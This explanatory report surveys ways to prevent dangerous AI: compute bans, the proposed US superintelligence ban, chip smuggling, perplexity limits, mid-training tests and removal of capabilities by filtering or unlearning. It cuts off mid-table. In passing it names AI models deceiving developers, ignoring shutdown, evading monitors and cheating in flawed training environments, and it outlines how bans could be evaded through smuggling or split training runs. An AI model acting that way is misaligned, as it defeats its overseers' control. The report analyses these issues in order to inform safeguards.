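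The main attraction of deterrence is that it needs no treaty. But it needs good intelligence, since a state can't threaten a training run it doesn't know about. Without an agreed compute line, each side also decides for itself which projects are intolerable, and could mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. Attacking it might start the sort of conflict that deterrence is supposed to avoid. The draft agreement includes a similar threat as its last step, after inspections and sanctions have given the accused country a chance to answer.

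A simpler proposal, which Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium, is to stop making advanced AI chips for a time. Rivals could independently check that production had stopped, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile and use a great deal of power. But a moratorium works only if the chips needed for dangerous AI don't exist yet, and in 2025 forecasters expected the total stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

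### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent attempt to write prevention into American law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses a different definition of the forbidden system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. Their short public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

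The bill extends the ban to systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for internal use.

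The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty," and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

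The bill is mainly meant to prevent dangerous systems from being built, but it also covers models that already exist. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. So a company that found a forbidden capability in a finished model would have to remove it or give up the model.

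Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might do, including many that people use now. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the leading companies would be in breach as soon as the law took effect. The objection to banning a system before it causes harm applies to any preventive law, and supporters can answer that acting after the harm may be too late. A more specific problem is that the bill describes the banned traits too broadly. A chatbot that bluffs in a game has deceived a human, for instance, and the bill would need a narrower definition to distinguish that from a model hiding its plans from its developer.

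Some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. The estimate of a six-month American lead supports their position. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not they were reached.

As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its odds in the Republican-controlled Congress as long. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In November, Casar suggested that the next Congress take up a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought this version might attract some Republicans.

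### Smuggled chips

Every design that limits compute assumes that governments can find out where the chips are. Current American export controls are the closest test of this, and chips have got past them. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

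Much of the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was still investigating. Nvidia therefore could not be certain where its chips had gone.

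A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP leaves little room for such losses. At the speed assumed above, about 260 H100s could reach that threshold in three months, and they would cost around $8 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 26,000 chips over the same period, which would be much harder to hide. A small smuggling ring could therefore break the ban without coming close to training the most advanced models, at least until better algorithms let it do more with each chip.

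Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that export controls are a weaker system than the one they propose. Under the draft agreement, governments would track each new chip from the factory, and inspectors would have a legal right of entry, which Nvidia lacked at Megaspeed. China, which currently has reasons to tolerate smuggling, would become one of the two main enforcers. These are good reasons to expect fewer chips to go missing in future, but the agreement would not recover those that already have, and every year of delay adds to their number.

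American lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely, through data centres in other countries, which requires no smuggling. A location tracker wouldn't reveal this, because the chips would be where their owner said they were. To catch a forbidden training run there, the authorities would have to check who is renting the chips and what they are using them for, which depends on the less mature monitoring tools.

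### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a run among many small clusters. Twenty-five groups of 16 H100s would each comply with the draft agreement's limit on unmonitored chips. Together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months if the connections between them did not slow the training.

Spreading a training run across cities slows it down, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the weights and links between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. Engineers can reduce the delay by having each site work for longer between exchanges, so a secret run spread over long distances is less efficient but still possible.

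A training run split across several sites would still be illegal, because the ban applies to the total compute, wherever the chips are. But it would be harder to notice, since no single site would use an unusual amount of electricity. The authorities would have to rely more on informants and on sales records that show one buyer behind many small purchases. Barnett and colleagues also suggest limits on the connections between chips, though these would protect only data centres the authorities already control. Lowering the 16-chip allowance would force violators to use more sites, but would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

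### Leaked algorithms

Algorithms are even harder to contain than chips, because a researcher can carry an important idea in their head. A leaked method, like copied weights, can't be taken back. If the method matched the transformer's 7.2-fold saving, the smuggling example would require about 36 chips instead of 260.

Better security inside companies would slow such leaks, and Barnett and colleagues judge that it needs significant work but no fundamental breakthrough. After a leak, the coalition could compensate by lowering its compute thresholds. Each reduction would bring more small projects under the rules and require closer monitoring, so the coalition could do this only a few times before the rules covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the research itself, so that there are fewer new methods to leak.

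Their plan for doing so relies on the small number of people who can do the research, and AI is making that number less important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had measured for March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. Interviewing scientists won't reveal what thousands of copies of a model are working on in a data centre.

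Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that the extra controls would be more invasive. They thought their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon after 2025. A version signed now would probably need limits on running models from the start, closer to those Aguirre proposed.

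## Judging before training which systems will be dangerous

To ban dangerous training runs, regulators have to identify them before they finish, and preferably before they start. Testers can question a finished model, attack its safeguards and check whether it helps a novice through laboratory work, but if it proves dangerous, it is too late to prevent its training. When a developer applies to begin a run, the regulator knows only the planned size of the network, the amount of data, the number of chips and the intended methods. The regulator therefore needs a proxy for danger that it can measure early and that rises with the finished model's capabilities.

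Training compute is the usual stand-in for how dangerous a system will be. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with figures showing that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can work out the compute for pretraining in advance from the number of weights in the model, N, and the number of tokens it will train on, D. A token is a word or part of a word. The standard approximation is

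C = 6 × N × D

When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six for each weight and each token. A model with 100 billion weights (10^11) and ten trillion tokens of training text (10^13) would need

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is six times the draft agreement's ban line and a little over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so N counts only those weights. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the compute depends on how many tasks the model attempts and how long it spends on each.

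A regulator can get the figure for training compute before training starts and check it later against the number of chips and how long they ran. But developers with better data, a better network design or better post-training can get a much more capable model from the same amount of compute. A regulator also can't tell from compute which abilities a model will have, because a run that leaves out all virology can use as much compute as one that includes it.

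In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that governments preparing AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models. He cited growing evidence that this approach might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning methods, which let a model compute for longer when it answers. Pretraining has not stalled and has since improved quickly. His point about the laws has held up better, because reasoning methods have added a great deal of ability that pretraining compute doesn't measure.

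### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute needed after n years is

C(n) = 10^26 / 6^n

This falls below 10^24 after about 2.6 years. At the threefold rate Scher and colleagues used, the same hundredfold saving takes about 4.2 years.

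To keep catching the same models at the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, about 120 H100s could reach the three-year threshold in three months, so the rule would by then cover many universities and small companies.

Some capable models already fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. The figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, but perhaps not all, since Anthropic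 added that many took considerably less than 10^26.

Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient, and he considers that reasonable.

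The disclosure also weakens plans that depend on monitoring large clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a framework that would let algorithmic progress become public on the assumption that authorities would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,600 H100s for three months, a tenth as many as a run of 10^26, so it is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest ones may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

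The draft agreement would be less affected by this problem than SB 53 is, because its threshold for a ban is a hundred times lower and would probably still cover most of today's frontier training runs. Crossing the threshold in California or the EU gives a developer extra duties, whereas the draft agreement would ban the model outright.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

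L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 100% adds 0 to the sum, one with a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30, so lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

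Loss has a practical advantage for prevention because developers track it throughout pretraining and can usually estimate a large run's final loss from smaller runs. A developer that had accepted a limit on loss could stop a run as it approached that limit, whereas it would learn the results of most safety tests only later.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore bring many abilities at once, including some that nobody was aiming for. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's measurements as a start.

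*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and use a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code that OpenAI kept out of training. The table below takes its values from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and the matching abilities from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The perplexity column is e raised to the power of the published value.

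| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason effectively in steps |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Do advanced work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

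Perplexity and log-perplexity are easy to confuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls the published values "perplexity scores", but they are log-perplexities. Perplexity can never be lower than 1, because no probability is higher than 1. A rule against going below 0.8 would stop OpenAI's latest models if it referred to log-perplexity, but no model if it referred to perplexity.

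Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for passing a limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants an industry standard to set the first limit and define the milestone for passing it. He didn't suggest a figure for that limit, but OpenAI has since suggested perplexity as the measure in its call for limits on superintelligence.

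There may be little time to choose one. Cotra and colleagues found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce major advances in pretraining methods as soon as 2027.

The recent trend is less certain than it looks from the figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Newer models also train on more code, which could raise their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov checked for this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by testing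 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the choice of test material made little difference to his results.

Judging what a given loss means for safety is harder. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The table lists what people found afterwards. 杨's account of the essay includes a warning that people have no tests yet for some of the abilities expected between 0.68 and 0.70. A regulator could forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately and still not know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

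People also cannot directly compare one company's losses with another's, because the figures depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit on loss that applied to every company would need a shared test text that developers could not train on, and a correction for differences in how models split text. Without these, people can learn little from a company's losses except whether they are rising or falling, and how fast.

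### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thinks a limit on loss would need other measures alongside it. He objects mainly that loss doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

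| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, found that the leading score rose by 14 points per year after reasoning models arrived, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress. This comparison is rough because, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses mostly internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public one. The two versions do agree to within about two points on o1 and o3.

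Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Loss is still informative when pretraining itself improves, and the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is the most capable system it uses internally. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, "but not an upper bound". The missing upper bound is the more serious problem for prevention, because a regulator needs to know how dangerous a model could turn out to be.

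A developer could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z. An inspector would spot this, but a small adjustment would be much easier to hide. Kaplan accepts that developers can game capability tests too, but thinks it would cost them more.

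Loss can rank models wrongly even when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.001 the tenth time. Its average loss is 0.79, mostly because of that one confident mistake. A more cautious model that gives the right token 0.6 eight times and 0.3 twice has an average loss of 0.65. If its top choice was wrong both of those times, it made twice as many mistakes but had the lower loss.

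If developers could not lower their loss any further, they would have good reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears could be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly designed one can reward a model for cheating or ignoring its instructions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

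Kaplan regards his evidence on alignment as only suggestive, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*. The incentive to rely on post-training and reasoning is easier to see. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from these methods. Developers have already made large gains this way without a cap to push them.

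Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the leading open-weight models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, the cap could at most roughly halve the rate of progress.

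Ivanov is unsure that his estimate would carry over, particularly if a cap made post-training the only way forward. Progress could then be faster than he estimates because developers would move staff and chips to post-training. It could also be slower because some open-weight models learn from the outputs of stronger models, and a cap would hold the stronger models back too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Their next models might then improve very quickly when the limit rose.

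These are good objections to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki asked for a limit that also used other measurements, and he had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Kaplan calls loss "still a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". They disagree mostly about which other measurements to add and how much weight to put on loss.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

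Besides tracking loss, Kaplan would score the capability of finished models with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based inside companies, like those Anthropic plans to admit, would check the results.

These measurements are closer to the actual danger. A model that can evade its monitors is a problem whatever its loss, and faster research shortens the time available to prepare for the next model. But the capability score and the evasion test both need a finished or nearly finished model. A developer can use them to decide whether to begin its next run, but not to predict what that run will produce. If the next model differs greatly from the last, the earlier results may be a poor guide to it.

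Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a related rule for the period just after training. If a new internal model could advance the frontier, companies would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would give testers time to examine it before it helped build a successor.

### Testing half-trained models

A test partway through a training run could provide better evidence, because testers would be examining the model itself. Companies' existing procedures could accommodate such tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities to look for, set the timing of tests and link the results to decisions about development or release. The EU code's lighter checks during training serve the same purpose.

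Half-trained models are hard to test. A base model continues text and may not follow instructions, so a poor answer to a question about viruses could be due more to how the question was asked than to a lack of knowledge. Testers would have to post-train a copy before each serious test. Even then, they would measure only the model's current ability, which more pretraining or a long round of reinforcement learning could increase. The most realistic tests are also slow. In the threat simulations that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt part of a simulated attack with and without the model, and testers compare their success rates. Few developers would pause a large training run several times for such tests.

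Forecasting could fill some of the gaps. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted how future models would perform on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It used a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then used that rating to predict its test scores. It made separate forecasts for models with basic and with more refined prompts and tools, since these can change the results considerably. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a release date doesn't show what a particular developer has put into a particular training run.

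The funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them in "if-then" commitments, which require safeguards once a model reaches a stated ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains one reason. Companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some maximum, but once a model can solve nearly everything in a test, the score no longer shows how much more it can do. The essay suggests using unsolved problems, although success on those would still show only the minimum the model can do.

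Testing a model partway through training is still useful because a bad result gives the developer a clear reason to stop, although a good result is much weaker evidence that it is safe to continue.

### The cost of getting it wrong

A regulator can err by blocking a harmless run or by allowing a dangerous one. Suppose p is the probability that a proposed run would produce a dangerous system, H is the harm to expect if it did, and B is the benefit lost by blocking a harmless run. Blocking the run is the better choice when

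p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when p is greater than B / (B + H). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the regulator should block any run with more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system. If the two are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. H also depends on how well people could control the system once it existed. Strong capability limits lower it and so justify allowing more runs.

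Nobody can put precise numbers into this formula, and much of the dispute over thresholds comes from different guesses about p and H. A developer can usually carry out a blocked run later, after better tests have shown that it is safe, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights have spread. This favours caution, but each blocked run adds to the losses from caution, such as medical research that starts years late. A strict rule in one country may also send the work to another.

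A regulator can accept many more false alarms from a threshold that only requires a developer to report a run or test the model than from one that bans training, because each mistake leads only to some extra time and paperwork. A compute threshold can therefore work tolerably well for reporting and still be far too crude for a ban.

Kaplan's figures show how difficult it would be to set a threshold for a ban using loss alone. Suppose models became dangerous at a capability score of 145, so that only o3 among the four OpenAI models was dangerous. A ban on models with log-perplexity below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which was harmless on this assumption, and allowed o3. A rule strict enough to block o3 would also have blocked GPT-4o, which scored 22 points lower. A capability test would have easily distinguished o3 from GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had trained both.

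## Taking a dangerous capability out of a model

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model while keeping the rest of the model intact. Before training, it can filter the relevant material out of the data so that the model never learns it. After training, it can train the model further until it loses the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Newer methods let the model learn the material but confine that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

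The attraction of all these methods is that a stolen or downloaded copy of the model lacks the ability too.

### Filtering the training data

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software. A keyword search, which takes little compute, first picks out documents that mention the dangerous subject. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts, then scores each of these documents. Developers discard those above a chosen score and train the model from scratch on the rest of the dataset.

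The classifier misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a dataset contained 1,000 hazardous documents, this classifier would find 980, miss 20 and remove about 1,250 harmless ones. The missed documents matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering is expensive, can lower the quality of the remaining data, and has to work across the many languages on the internet.

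One way to waste less is to remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and its useful neighbour. They measured the effect as a slowdown,

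S = C / C′

where C is the compute used to train the filtered model and C′ is the compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, S was about 30 when they removed documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects.

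Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford also found that a model trained with medical tokens removed could still learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, it declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model, apparently because it could easily recognise unfamiliar material.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main experiment on filtering used larger models and a subject closer to the real danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the full data, and others on data from which documents related to biological threats had been removed.

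Roughly 92% of the documents in the main dataset contained fewer than two terms from the researchers' keyword list and were kept. The stricter filter discarded the rest. In the last phase of pretraining, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that contained two or more of the terms, which reduced the share discarded in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

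O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Some questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored close to chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

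The researchers then trained the models on the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge.

This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the models originally trained on. Filtering therefore protects far less than never training the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding suitable material would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect.

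Filtering also did not stop the models from using information they were given. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at this. No defence or combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

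Filtering worked on knowledge, but there is less reason to expect it to work on behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than to preventing a model from resisting its operators.

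### What developers have filtered

By 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic has since published a study of filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as showing that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

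Developers of some specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have reported what they left out of the training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, which made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only a little worse on other proteins.

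Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models of several sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Unfiltered models improved considerably at predicting the effects of mutations from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much on other proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones.

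However, further training restored nearly all the lost performance at modest cost, even in the largest models. Suitable data is easier to find here than for weapons, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They are more hopeful about controlling data, because training their models on some families of viruses mostly did not improve performance on others.

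### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers a problem afterwards would have to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning takes far less computation because it changes the finished model. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts, then adjusts the weights to make the model worse on the forget set without harming its performance on the retain set.

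One of the best-known methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Training reduces the total

F + a × R

where F is the distance between the model's activations on the forget set and a fixed random pattern, R is the amount by which its activations on the retain set have changed, and a sets how much weight to give to ordinary knowledge. As F falls, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. As long as R stays small, the model handles other subjects much as before.

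In the Deep Ignorance experiment, circuit breaking, which is related to RMU, lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did. But the effect disappeared quickly when the model was trained further, even on unrelated text. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares such training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. They also trained their filtered models on false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct than ignorance. This often raised the models' scores on the questions, perhaps because the false documents still made them familiar with the subject.

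Unlearning therefore aims to remove a capability, but the result is often closer to a restriction on its use. That may be adequate for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where customers can't change the weights, but it is a poor basis for publishing the weights.

### Confining knowledge to a part of the model

Knowledge is hard to remove after ordinary training because it is spread across the weights, so several research groups have tried to control where the model stores it during training. Shilov and colleagues call their method selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as being about that subject, only the reserved weights change. They switch the reserved part off on some of the other texts so that the model learns to work without it. After training, they set the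 reserved weights to zero.

They tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At the same level of performance on general topics, their model did worse on biology than either of two models trained on filtered data. It was as hard to retrain on biology as the more strictly filtered model, and it needed seven times as much biology text to relearn the subject as a model treated with RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

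This method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes better. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. The unlabelled stories had mostly changed the reserved weights anyway, because those weights were already specialised in Spanish.

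Roland and colleagues developed a version with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. A single training run can supply 16 different models, since each module can be on or off. In models with up to 5 billion weights, the method worked about as well as filtering, and it did better when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, a filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with its modules removed.

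No one has yet tested either method at the scale of the leading models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, would erode the separation.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tested removal on a much larger model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the cyber-offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, before publishing the weights. It did this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in to measure the difference.

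*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
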